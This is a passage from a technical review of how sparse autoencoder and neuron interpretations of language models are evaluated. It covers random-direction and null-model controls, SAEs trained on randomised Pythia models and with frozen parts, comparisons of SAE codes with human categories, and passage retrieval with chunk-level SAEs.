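To find out how common this was, the researchers represented each of 624,712 sentences from four corpora by BERT's 768 last-layer activations at a special token placed before it. They scored each sentence's vector e against a direction v by the dot product e·v and took the ten sentences with the highest scores. For a neuron, v has a 1 in that neuron's place and zeros elsewhere, so the score is the neuron's activation. They also ranked sentences along random directions, which mix all the neurons, and drew some sets of ten sentences at random.

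Two annotators then looked for a pattern in each list, such as a shared subject, a shared phrase or even a similar length. They knew which corpus the sentences came from but not whether a list was top-ranked or random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
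| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators found far fewer patterns in the random lists, so they were not simply imagining them. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. With so few lists, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, if a pattern were a sign that the model had learned to detect something, random directions should have produced hardly any. The patterns also changed with the corpus, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

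The researchers also compared far more cases automatically, using 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. In any single corpus, 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and token showed such a trend. A random order would give 1.7%, since only 2 of the 120 possible orders of five groups are steady. Only 1.9% of the pairs showed a trend in all four corpora, so about 6% to 8% of the trends in any one corpus also appeared in the other three. Even between the two corpora from Wikipedia, fewer than half of the trends in one appeared in the other.

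Some of the trends that survived are probably real. The rate was 1.9%, compared with the roughly 0.5% expected from multiplying the corpora's separate rates if the corpora were unrelated. The tokens that followed the largest number of neurons were quotation marks and common words such as "can", "is" and "was", so the general directions in BERT may have more to do with grammar and style than with subjects.

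### Why almost any direction looked meaningful

If a corpus's sentences form three clusters, about recipes, football and songs, the sentences furthest along any direction in the embedding space will mostly come from whichever cluster extends furthest that way. They will share a subject even if the direction has nothing to do with it. In a corpus with other clusters, the sentences furthest along the same direction will share a different subject.

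Bolukbasi and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, so the four corpora do occupy different regions of BERT's space. To test whether the patterns came from clusters, the researchers took each top-ranked sentence and found its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. They then compared two histograms, one of the similarities between top-ranked sentences and their neighbours, and one of the similarities among the top-ranked sentences themselves. If a direction merely picks out a cluster, the histograms should overlap. They measured this with a version of Jaccard overlap:

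L(h, h′) = Σ_i min(h_i, h′_i) / Σ_i max(h_i, h′_i)

where h_i and h′_i are the heights of the two histograms in bin i. The average score was 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the rest (p = 0.0004). The paper concludes that the patterns arise mainly from local geometry. The result does support a connection, but a difference between two averages hardly establishes how many of the patterns it explains. Within individual corpora the evidence was weaker, with p-values from 0.009 to 0.09.

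If this explanation is right, a list of top-activating examples can be little more than a list of neighbours. The ten sentences share a subject because they lie close together, and they would share it whichever direction was used to find them. If a researcher finds that a feature's strongest examples are coherent and that their codes are close together, both findings may therefore reflect the same fact.

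A small number of unusual sentences also took up many of the places on the lists. The Quora lists had 7,680 places, ten for each of the 768 neurons, but contained only 4,551 different questions. The 1% of questions furthest from the others took 48% of the places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared on 56 lists. Hubs in a nearest-neighbour search also take up many places, although those in the simulations of Radovanović and colleagues lay near the centre of the data. Outliers were not the main cause of the illusion, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or 10% of the questions.

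The study covers one model, with one vector per sentence, and mainly its last layer. The researchers checked two earlier layers only informally. The study also tests neurons, and SAEs exist partly because neurons are hard to interpret. An SAE feature is inactive on most texts, whereas BERT's neurons have some value on every sentence, so the 80% figure is not a good estimate for SAEs. The case for a control still applies to SAEs, because without the random directions, the researchers could have taken the patterns in 80% of the neuron lists as a success.

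### What counts as a control for an SAE

A null model is a version of the system that lacks the thing a researcher hopes to detect. If an interpretability method gives equally good results on the null model, those results can't be evidence for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis appeared to find activity in a dead fish. It proposes comparing the score of an explanation, T_obs, with the scores from B null models:

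p = (1 + number of null models with T_null ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

With three null models, p cannot fall below 1/4 even if the real system beats all of them. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 null models, which uses a lot of compute if each one requires training a new SAE.

The choice of null model matters as much as the score. The paper suggests several, including random weights, partly trained models, shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. Rotation would be a poor control for an SAE, because an SAE with its directions rotated to match would produce the same codes. Shuffling the labels in a neighbour check shows what precision the pool would give by chance, but not whether a good score required a trained language model or a trained SAE. Two groups have studied those questions separately, one by randomising the language model and the other by randomising parts of the SAE.

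### SAEs on untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models that had learned nothing. They compared five versions of each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the table below, an embedding is the list of numbers with which a model first represents a token.

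| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
| Randomised except embeddings | learned | random |
| Randomised throughout | random but fixed for each token | random |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Control | new noise every time a token occurs | learned |

For the two randomised versions, they drew each set of weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. They then trained TopK SAEs with 32 active features per token on 100 million tokens of web text.

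They scored 100 features sampled from each SAE. A language model wrote a label for each feature, then was shown passages with certain tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

For the largest model tested, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control's result was close to 0.5. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smaller models. SAE reconstructions were also roughly as accurate for randomised models as for trained ones, and usually much less accurate for the control.

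The control kept all the trained weights except the embeddings, and it did worst. It had no consistent vector for each token. The versions with random weights had learned nothing, but they still used the same input vector each time a token appeared. This suggests that much of the score comes from recognising tokens.

Examples in the paper's appendix support the same conclusion. In a fully randomised model, one feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic label was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Another was active on "Christian", mostly in the name Hans Christian Andersen, and its label referred to religion and technology. In a model at step 0, a feature was active on the token "trainers" whether it meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes, and its label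 began with "people who train others".

Trained models had such features too. One was active on passages about slaughtered soldiers and goats, and also on Slaughtneil, an Irish place name. Its label mentioned words with a violent connotation, and it scored 0.84. Another, labelled 'The color "black"', scored 0.99. That label predicts the marked token almost perfectly, even though the examples included the Black Panthers and "Black America", which are not about the color.

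One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took its strongest examples and calculated p_t, the share of the total activation that fell on token t. They then computed the entropy

H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

which is zero if all the activation falls on one token and grows as it spreads over more. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In randomised models it stayed low. Entropy is not a measure of meaning by itself, since it was also high in the control, where features were active on seemingly arbitrary words. The two measures work better together. Only the trained models had features whose activation was spread over many tokens and whose labels still predicted it well.

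Why random networks have any such structure is less clear. Part of the answer may be that they preserve what is in their input. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz + ε, where z is a sparse list of features, D holds their directions and ε is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

which has the same sparse features in new directions, so an SAE can look for them just as before. In simulations, random networks also seemed to make some inputs sparser. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in language models.

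Commenters on an early version, in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, accepted the results but blamed the scoring method. Single-token features are the easiest to label and predict, and random models have plenty of them. One commenter said they would bet strongly that features from random networks are qualitatively much worse. Another pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had run a similar test on a one-layer model in 2023. Its random version produced many single-token features, such as "span" and "nature". Other features were active on arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers found no interpretations of these that made much sense.

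That reply seems largely right, and the entropy results support it. But even on that account, a high score does not distinguish a feature for a word from a feature for a meaning, which is the distinction that matters for testing concepts. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, and they note that they tested only one family of models and used only one language model as the judge. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, raise the related problem that a score based on a label depends on the quality of both the label and the feature. A test that asks a judge to spot an intruder among the examples can avoid this problem.

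### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Two findings gave them reason to doubt the usual evidence. On artificial data with known features, three of the four types of SAE they tried captured about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. After 5% of its training on real activations, an SAE already captured 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points.

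They built three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can change, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen encoder, the scores that determine which features are active come from random directions, and the decoder learns to make use of them.

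They trained these and ordinary SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, open models from Google and Meta. The table gives averages over three training runs at layer 12 of Gemma, for SAEs that average 160 active features per token.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
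| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. In probing, the researchers pick the feature or features that best separate texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measure how accurately a simple classifier can predict the property from them. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. In editing, they replace some of the features for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The editing score is the average of two results: whether the intended fact changes, such as the country, and whether other facts stay the same, such as the language spoken there.

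They also scored 200 features of each SAE for interpretability. One language model wrote a label from a feature's strongest examples, and another used the label to distinguish 50 texts on which the feature was active from 50 random texts on which it was not. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder.

The paper's summary that the baselines match trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. The summary compares a trained SAE with the best baseline on each measure, which is not always the same one. In the table above, the frozen decoder comes closest on one-feature probing but does badly on editing. In 30 comparisons across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on one-feature probing in 21 and on editing in 20. The probing gaps are often small but usually favour the trained SAEs.

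The editing scores also need careful interpretation because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. It would fail to change the intended fact but preserve all the others. On Llama, one frozen SAE that captured none of the variance still scored 0.485, while the trained SAEs scored about 0.53. At layer 19 of Gemma, scores ranged only from 0.49 to 0.51. In these cases the baselines are close to the trained SAEs mainly because neither could edit much. The result at layer 12 is more surprising, since the soft-frozen decoder edited as well as the trained SAE and both scored far above 0.5.

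The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction w with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r has the form

w = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is a direction at right angles to r that training can choose. The feature can therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any useful direction, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a feature has practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary target. That is true, but a partial match may be enough to do well on these tests. On the other hand, performance held up when they tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves a weight of only 0.31 for u. Editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and one-feature probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

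The frozen encoder is the most relevant of these baselines for a neighbour check. The other two have encoders that learned from the data, so it is unsurprising that their features have coherent examples. With this random encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, so the measure did distinguish learned codes from random ones. Even so, 30% is notable, because nothing had trained those features to respond to anything in particular.

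The interpretability test also used easy negatives. A set of 50 random texts will seldom include one that uses "doctor" to mean "falsify", so a feature that responds to the word itself could pass the test with the label "medical people". A researcher has to include such texts deliberately to catch this kind of feature.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train the three baselines on the same data, repeat the training where possible, and report the gap on each measure separately. The features in their artificial data occurred independently, unlike those in language. On a benchmark with correlated features, the TopK SAE again recovered the true features much better than the others. It did not have the same advantage on Gemma, where frozen versions of the TopK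 SAE remained competitive with the trained one.

### How the same errors affect neighbour lists

Choosing striking examples is probably the easiest mistake to make. Korznikov and colleagues illustrate their baselines with features for future deadlines, measurements and kindness, which they chose from the best-scoring of their 200 features. These examples show that a constrained SAE can produce such features, but not how often. Researchers can select neighbour lists in the same way. If a random list of ten sentences has a pattern 14% of the time, as in the BERT study, someone who reads ten random lists has a 78% chance of finding at least one with a pattern (1 − 0.86¹⁰), and someone who reads twenty has a 95% chance. A single good neighbour list in a paper is therefore weak evidence unless the researcher chose the query before seeing its neighbours.

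A feature's strongest activations are also a tiny and unusual subset of its activations. Ten Quora questions are 0.006% of that corpus. In the trained Pythia model, three top examples for a feature labelled as representing economic concepts all contained the phrase "Economic Development" in the name of a fund or an agency. These examples do not show whether the feature is also active on child development or software development, or on economics under another name. Finding out requires looking at weaker activations and at texts where the feature is inactive.

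A neighbour list also leaves out most of the ranking. The five closest texts to "The doctor was late" might all be about late doctors while a paraphrase about a surgeon sits at rank 300. Someone reading the list could spot an unrelated text in it, but wouldn't know that the paraphrase was missing. Precision@5 would be perfect, so only a measure such as Recall@k would show the omission.

Naming a pattern after seeing the texts makes coincidences look meaningful, because there are so many patterns to choose from. Suppose there are 50 unrelated properties a sentence might have, such as mentioning a city or containing a number, and each is present in 10% of sentences. There is a 7% chance that at least three of ten random sentences share a given property, but a 97% chance that at least three share at least one of the 50. Real annotators are stricter, since both found a pattern in only 14% of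 the random lists, but they vary widely. In the BERT study, one annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per list and another recorded 1.6.

With neighbours, the query makes this even easier. Suppose the closest texts to "The doctor was late" are "The nurse was late", "The train was late" and "The doctor was tall". A reader could decide the list is about medical people or about delays, and count two good neighbours out of three either way. A reader who had decided beforehand that a neighbour must be about a medical person being late would count one.

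If a corpus covers few topics, the lists of neighbours can be coherent even when the features don't group texts by subject. In a pool of mostly song questions, most neighbours of a song question will also be about songs. Comparing the result with chance corrects for this, but does not test whether the same features would group texts by subject in another corpus. The BERT study suggests repeating the check with the same queries in a second corpus.

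Simply merging several corpora may create a different problem. BERT's vectors for Quora questions, encyclopaedia sentences and lines from novels lay in separate regions, so a sentence's nearest neighbours in a mixed pool could mostly be texts of the same kind. They would share a style and format, and often a subject, because encyclopaedias and novels tend to be about different things. This could partly explain the coherent neighbourhoods that Bolik and colleagues found in The Pile, which combines many sources. A fairer pool would contain texts on the query's subject from a different source and texts on other subjects from the same source. A search that matches only style would then rank the wrong texts first.

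## Neighbourhoods of text snippets compared with human categories

Bolik and colleagues tested the neighbourhoods of SAE codes in two ways. First, they grouped text snippets whose codes overlapped and inspected the groups by eye. The groups looked coherent. Second, they measured whether overlap between codes reproduces categories that psychologists had recorded decades earlier. The codes did group words by meaning, but usually no better than the activations they came from.

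### Groups of snippets around a seed

The printed groups come from Google's Gemma 3 270M model and an SAE with about 16,000 features. Bolik and colleagues computed the token-level score for every pair of the 30,000 snippets, which is the average number of active features that a token shares with its best match in the other snippet. They then built a browser where the user picks a seed snippet and a threshold. The browser lists every snippet whose score with the seed reaches the threshold and shades the tokens that overlap most.

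The printed examples used a threshold of 25. The SAE has a target of 60 to 150 active features per token, so this threshold requires a snippet's tokens to share, on average, between a sixth and two fifths of their features with the seed's. A top-k check returns k neighbours for every query, even when the matches are poor, whereas a threshold leaves a seed that resembles nothing else without a group. Someone browsing the groups therefore mostly sees seeds for which the codes produced matches.

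The researchers say that they drew their examples at random and that these are representative, which guards against showing only the best groups. However, they report no baseline for comparison, whether from random snippets, word matching or the dense activations.

The examples also show how easily a label can fit a group only loosely. One group, according to the paper, is about political conferences. Its first ten snippets include a United Nations summit, a NATO summit and a meeting of premiers in Moncton, but also a Microsoft executive at an innovation festival, a panel on natural beauty and some news from a New York cancer centre. The tokens with the most overlap were often the host city or organisation. "News that places people at a named city or institution" would describe the list better, but nobody would have chosen that relevance rule in advance.

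The snippets in another group, supposedly about mathematical proofs, are algebra exercises with answers, such as "Suppose 4*v - 28 = 4*a". The strongest overlap was on individual digits. In a group about Donald Trump, five of the ten snippets repeat a politician's name in full and then run straight into another headline, which looks like text copied from a web page's template. The snippets share a subject, a format and perhaps a source, and the group alone can't show which of these the codes picked up. Bolik and colleagues call the browser qualitative evidence, which seems about right.

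### Recovering categories that people use

For the quantitative test, Bolik and colleagues needed items whose categories did not depend on their own interpretation. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, had digitised three psychology studies from the 1970s, with 1,049 items in 34 categories such as birds, fruit and furniture. Participants had also rated how typical each item was of its category. Shani and colleagues compared these data with the dense representations of more than 40 models. Bolik and colleagues repeated the comparison with SAE codes in eight models.

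This design suits a test of meaning because "robin" and "hawk" share no word and both appear in the same frame, "This is a …", so shared wording can explain little of any grouping. The dense version averages the activations over an item's tokens and compares items by cosine similarity. The SAE version takes the union of the sets of active features over the same tokens and compares items by Jaccard overlap.

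The researchers turned each similarity s into a distance, 1 − s, and grouped the items with K-medoids, setting K to the number of human categories. This method picks K items as centres, assigns every other item to its nearest centre, and swaps centres for other items as long as that lowers the total distance. It works with Jaccard overlap because it needs only the distances between pairs, whereas the more common k-means averages the items in each group.

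To score the result, they compared the human categories U with the computed groups V. Let N be the number of items, a_i the size of category i, b_j the size of group j, and n_ij the number of items in both. The mutual information

I(U; V) = Σ_ij (n_ij / N) log(N n_ij / (a_i b_j))

measures how much an item's group reveals about its category. On its own it rewards small groups. If every item had a group to itself, the group would determine the category perfectly, but the grouping would be useless. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this by subtracting E[I], the average for random groupings with the same sizes:

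AMI = (I(U; V) − E[I]) / (max(H(U), H(V)) − E[I])

H is the entropy, the amount of information needed to say which category or group an item belongs to. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0. If a program sorts 20 birds and 20 fruits into two groups of 20 and puts two of each in the wrong group, it has placed 90% of the items correctly, but its AMI is only about 0.52.

The table shows the highest AMI that each representation reached at any layer. Each Gemma model has six SAEs, which differ in how many features they have and how many are active at a time.

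| Model | Dense activations | Best SAE | Worst SAE | SAEs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.463 | 0.379 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.391 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.466 | 0.367 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.461 | 0.357 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.444 | 0.271 | 6 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.304 | 0.218 | 0.217 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.297 | 0.295 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 1 |

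All of these scores are well above chance. They are better evidence than the snippet groups that the codes carry meaning, because the items share little wording and the categories existed before the experiment.

The codes seldom improved on the activations, though. The best SAE scored below the activations in five of the eight models, and only 4 of the 35 SAEs scored above them. The codes also had more chances to score well, because the best of six SAEs was compared with a single dense representation. In the three largest Gemma models, where the best SAE scored higher, the activations scored lower than in the smaller models, while the best SAE score hardly changed.

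In every Gemma model, the best SAE was one of those with the most active features. Zaigrajew and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how well codes preserve CLIP's neighbourhoods. One would expect this pattern if codes inherit most of their neighbours from the activations.

However, some of the gap may come from the change of formula, since only the dense version keeps strengths. Also comparing the codes by cosine similarity would have shown how much of the gap was due to the formula.

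The categories seem to emerge as the model processes the word. When Bolik and colleagues used the model's input embeddings, which it looks up before any processing, the dense AMI was only 0.06 to 0.12. An SAE applied to those embeddings scored below 0.1. Shani and colleagues report a much higher average of about 0.45 for input embeddings, but in their detailed results most models of this type score about 0.1 or lower, which agrees with Bolik and colleagues' later findings.

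A whole code also contains many features unrelated to the categories in question. To exclude them, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, wrote down the property of interest, kept only the features with similar labels, and clustered texts by the Jaccard overlap of those features. On 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and style, this recovered each property more precisely than dense embeddings, which mainly grouped the paragraphs by topic.

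Jiang and colleagues' example with real data is more ambiguous. They clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems. Dense embeddings grouped the solutions by what the problem was about, such as money or travel times. SAE codes, limited to the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", grouped them by how people had written them. One group used transition words such as "First" and "Then", another used "so" and "since", and a third just stated the calculations. This grouping is useful and the dense embeddings missed it, but the first two groups depend on particular words. Ma and colleagues found that many supposed reasoning features respond to such words, so selecting features by label does not guarantee that neighbours share a way of reasoning.

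### Typical and untypical members

People find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. To test whether codes reflect this, Bolik and colleagues measured the overlap between each item's code and the code of its category's name, such as "bird". They ranked the items in each category by this overlap and compared the ranking with the human one using Spearman's correlation. If d_i is the difference between item i's two ranks and there are n items without ties, then

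ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_i d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no consistent relationship. Suppose people rank five birds as robin, sparrow, hawk, chicken, penguin. If the codes swap robin with sparrow and hawk with chicken, the squared rank differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. If the codes give the order hawk, chicken, robin, penguin, sparrow, the squared differences add up to 22 and ρ is −0.1.

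For most categories, the correlations fluctuated around zero, in the larger models as well as the smallest. The dense activations did little better. Some fluctuation is due to chance, since random rankings of 31 items, roughly the average category size here, have correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.18. A weak relationship could therefore be hard to see in individual categories, but a strong one would be clear.

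Shani and colleagues found weak relationships in dense representations. For most of the text-generating models they tested, input embeddings gave correlations below 0.15. Word2Vec, a much older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.35 to 0.44. In most models, the layer that best separated the categories captured typicality less well than the input embeddings did.

Jaccard overlap is also poorly suited to this purpose. A perfect feature for birds might be strongly active on "robin" and weakly active on "penguin". Its strength would reflect typicality, but the active set would include it in both cases, regardless of strength. The rest of the overlap depends on unrelated features. Long names make this worse because taking the union of every token's features lowers the overlap with a short category name. Averaging activations does not have this effect.

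A low correlation also does not mean that a model lacks information about typicality. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate items from 1 to 10. Across eight categories, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.69 with those of English speakers. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian categories, compared the probabilities that models assigned to sentences of the form "X is a type of Y" when X was an item that people often name and when it was one they seldom name. The models picked out the more familiar item more reliably when the difference in familiarity was large. These studies show that similarity between representations is only one way to look for information about typicality, but they used other models and other human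 data, so they do not show that Gemma's activations contain it.

People do not fully agree on typicality either. Gupta and colleagues compared human rankings from five languages for items found in all five datasets. The average correlations between languages ranged from 0.25 to 0.71, with the highest between English and French. The lowest may be partly because the Portuguese rankings came from children.

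Typicality is a stricter requirement than shared meaning. A feature that is equally active on robins and penguins, and inactive on bats, would capture the concept of a bird very well but would not help rank birds by typicality. The near-zero correlations count against the idea that overlap between codes mirrors human concepts in detail, but the category scores are more relevant to whether neighbours share a meaning.

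### Adding adjectives to a noun

A yellow shovel is still a shovel. If a code were a list of the properties of the thing described, adding "yellow" should add features without removing any. Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 chains of phrases, each starting with a noun and adding up to five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. Every phrase appeared in the frame "This is a …". They compared the codes at the noun's own tokens, which come after the adjectives, so the model had already read the description. With S_0 the active set for the bare noun and S_k the set after k adjectives, the share of features lost is

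R = |S_0 \ S_k| / |S_0|

where S_0 \ S_k contains the features in S_0 that are missing from S_k. In the 270-million-parameter model the loss was typically between 20% and 60%. It rose with the number of adjectives, but the first one usually had the largest effect. It also rose with depth, and in the deeper layers of most models a single adjective was enough to switch off about half of the noun's features.

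The SAEs for GPT-2 small are TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token, so some loss is inevitable. If that number is 32 and "yellow" activates eight new features at the token "shovel", eight old ones must become inactive, a loss of 25%. The Gemma SAEs instead give each feature its own threshold, so their active sets can grow, but they also lost features.

The loss is not inherent in the SAE method either. The researchers trained other SAEs on artificial activations, which they made by adding known directions together. They compared the set of features active for the sum of two directions with the union of the sets active for each direction alone. When the SAE had enough features, the two sets mostly agreed, with Jaccard overlaps typically between 0.8 and 1. The artificial directions were nearly perpendicular and, unlike real concepts, occurred independently.

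Interference may explain the difference. Real feature directions are not exactly perpendicular, so adding "yellow" can lower the score of an unrelated feature. If a feature is 0.3 above its threshold, and the "yellow" direction has strength 8 and an inner product of −0.05 with that feature's encoder row, the score falls by 0.4 and the feature switches off. To test whether interference could cause these losses, Bolik and colleagues added random combinations of up to 2,000 feature directions to the noun's activation.

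In the Gemma models, adding positive amounts of these directions produced losses of a similar size in some layers, mainly early and middle ones, but the real losses grew towards the later layers. GPT-2, Llama and Mistral reacted very differently from Gemma in the simulation, although all the models had similar losses on real phrases. The researchers conclude that interference may contribute to the losses but does not fully explain them. The simulation is a rough guide because they scaled each combination to the length of the original activation, and one adjective probably changes the activation much less.

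They also considered feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one. The Gemma SAEs were trained with the Matryoshka method, which is meant to reduce absorption. If absorption were the main cause, these SAEs should have behaved differently from the others, but they did not. This argument is weaker than it looks because the SAEs without Matryoshka training belonged to different language models. A fair comparison would train both kinds on the same model.

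A simpler possibility is that many of the lost features respond to the words just before the noun. Changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel" puts an adjective between "a" and "shovel", so features for a noun directly after an article, or for the word pair "a shovel", should switch off. Dooms and Wilhelm found many features for common token pairs in GPT-2 SAEs, so there may be many here too. Such features would also help explain why the first adjective matters most. Testing this explanation would require a control phrase that changes the preceding words but not the description of the object.

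The same reasoning applies to the features that survive. A feature for the token "shovel" would survive any number of adjectives. The smaller losses in early layers are therefore not evidence that those layers have more conceptual features, because early layers may just have more features for the word itself.

Barely active and strongly active features also count equally in the loss rate. In the 270-million-parameter model, about 80% of the lost features that had been active in earlier layers had scores close to zero at the noun, rather than strongly negative ones. In Mistral, however, almost all of these scores were clearly negative. A measure that included strength might show a smaller change in the Gemma models, particularly if many of the lost features had been weak to begin with.

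Features that appear and disappear in this way could still have predictable combined effects on the model's output. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests this as a separate question by keeping or removing sets of features and checking whether their joint effect equals the sum of their individual effects.

A neighbour check compares the change an adjective makes to a noun's code with the code's distance from other items. Suppose a noun has 100 active features, and adding an adjective removes 40 and introduces 40 new ones. The two codes then share 60 of 140 features, an overlap of 0.43. That would be a poor result if "This is a bucket" overlapped with "This is a shovel" by 0.5, but a good one if no other noun overlapped by more than 0.3. Bolik and colleagues do not report this comparison. A researcher could make it with their 200 chains by taking the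 longest phrase in each as a query and checking whether its own bare noun ranks first among the 200.

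## Retrieving related passages that share few words

Bolik and colleagues kept shared wording out of their test by comparing single words and short names. Avoiding shared wording is harder with longer texts, because two passages about the same thing usually repeat some words. Wang and colleagues therefore selected pairs of passages from the same document that had few words in common, and tested whether SAE codes could match them. Each query had one correct answer in a fixed pool, so the test is close to a controlled top-k check.

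### Encoding a passage instead of a token

The experiment compares five kinds of SAE. All encode activations from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open language model from Alibaba. They have the same number of features and were trained on the same text, but differ in what they encode and what they have to reconstruct.

| SAE | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | each token | the same token |
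| Temporal | each token | the same token, with similar codes for adjacent tokens |
| Mean-Chunk | average of passage A | average of passage A |
| Cross-Chunk | average of passage A | average of passage B |
| Joint-Chunk | average of passage A | both averages |

BatchTopK is a standard SAE, except that it keeps the strongest features across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. Bhalla and colleagues designed the Temporal SAE to keep some features steady from one token to the next.

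The other three encode chunks, which are passages of 32 to 512 tokens. If h_t is the activation at token t of a chunk with L tokens, the SAE's input is the average

μ = (1/L) Σ_t h_t

For training, the researchers cut adjacent chunks A and B from the same document and ran the language model on each separately, so the activations for A contain no information from B. Apart from a scaling factor and a term that revives unused features, the loss for Cross-Chunk is

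½ (‖x̂(μ_A) − μ_B‖² + ‖x̂(μ_B) − μ_A‖²)

where x̂(μ_A) is the decoder's output when the encoder receives μ_A. Suppose A describes how a volcano erupted and B describes the evacuation of the villages below it. The exact wording of A is little help in predicting B, but knowing that A is about a volcano helps a lot. The loss therefore favours features for whatever the two passages have in common. Mean-Chunk has no such incentive, since any trace of wording that survives the averaging still helps it reconstruct its own input.

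### Finding a passage from the same document

In the retrieval test, Wang and colleagues paired two passages from the same document, with a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.1 between their sets of words. They used one passage as the query and put the other in a pool with 748 passages of the same token length from other documents. They then ranked the pool by the cosine similarity between each passage's code and the query's. For the token-level SAEs, a passage's code was the average of its tokens' codes.

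A random ranking would put the partner in the top five for 0.7% of queries. Cross-Chunk did so for 77.0%, and Temporal, the better of the two token-level SAEs, for 64.1%. So even the token-level codes contain a lot of information about which passages belong together.

The researchers also ranked the same pools by word overlap and by the language model's own activations. They plot the scores for both baselines but do not state them in the text. They write that token-level SAEs "fall short" in this setting and that their approach "closes the gap", which may mean that the activations did better than the token-level codes. It is unclear from these remarks whether Cross-Chunk improved on the activations, or by how much.

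The word-overlap baseline was bound to do badly because it ranks candidates by Jaccard overlap, which the researchers limited for the partner when they selected the pairs, but not for the other candidates. BM25 would have been harder to beat because it gives rare words more weight. Two passages with 80 distinct words each can share 14 and still have an overlap below 0.1. If one of the 14 is "Krakatoa", BM25 would probably rank the partner near the top, whereas Jaccard gives the name no more weight than "the". The query and its partner share no content words in the paper's printed example, about volcanic activity, but the limit does not guarantee this for other pairs.

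The limit may also be weaker for passages of different lengths. If a short passage has 24 different words and a long one has 240, their overlap cannot exceed 0.1, even if the long passage contains every word of the short one. The training pairs included pairs like this. If the test pairs did too, some of the longer passages could have contained most of the words in the shorter ones.

### Related passages are not paraphrases

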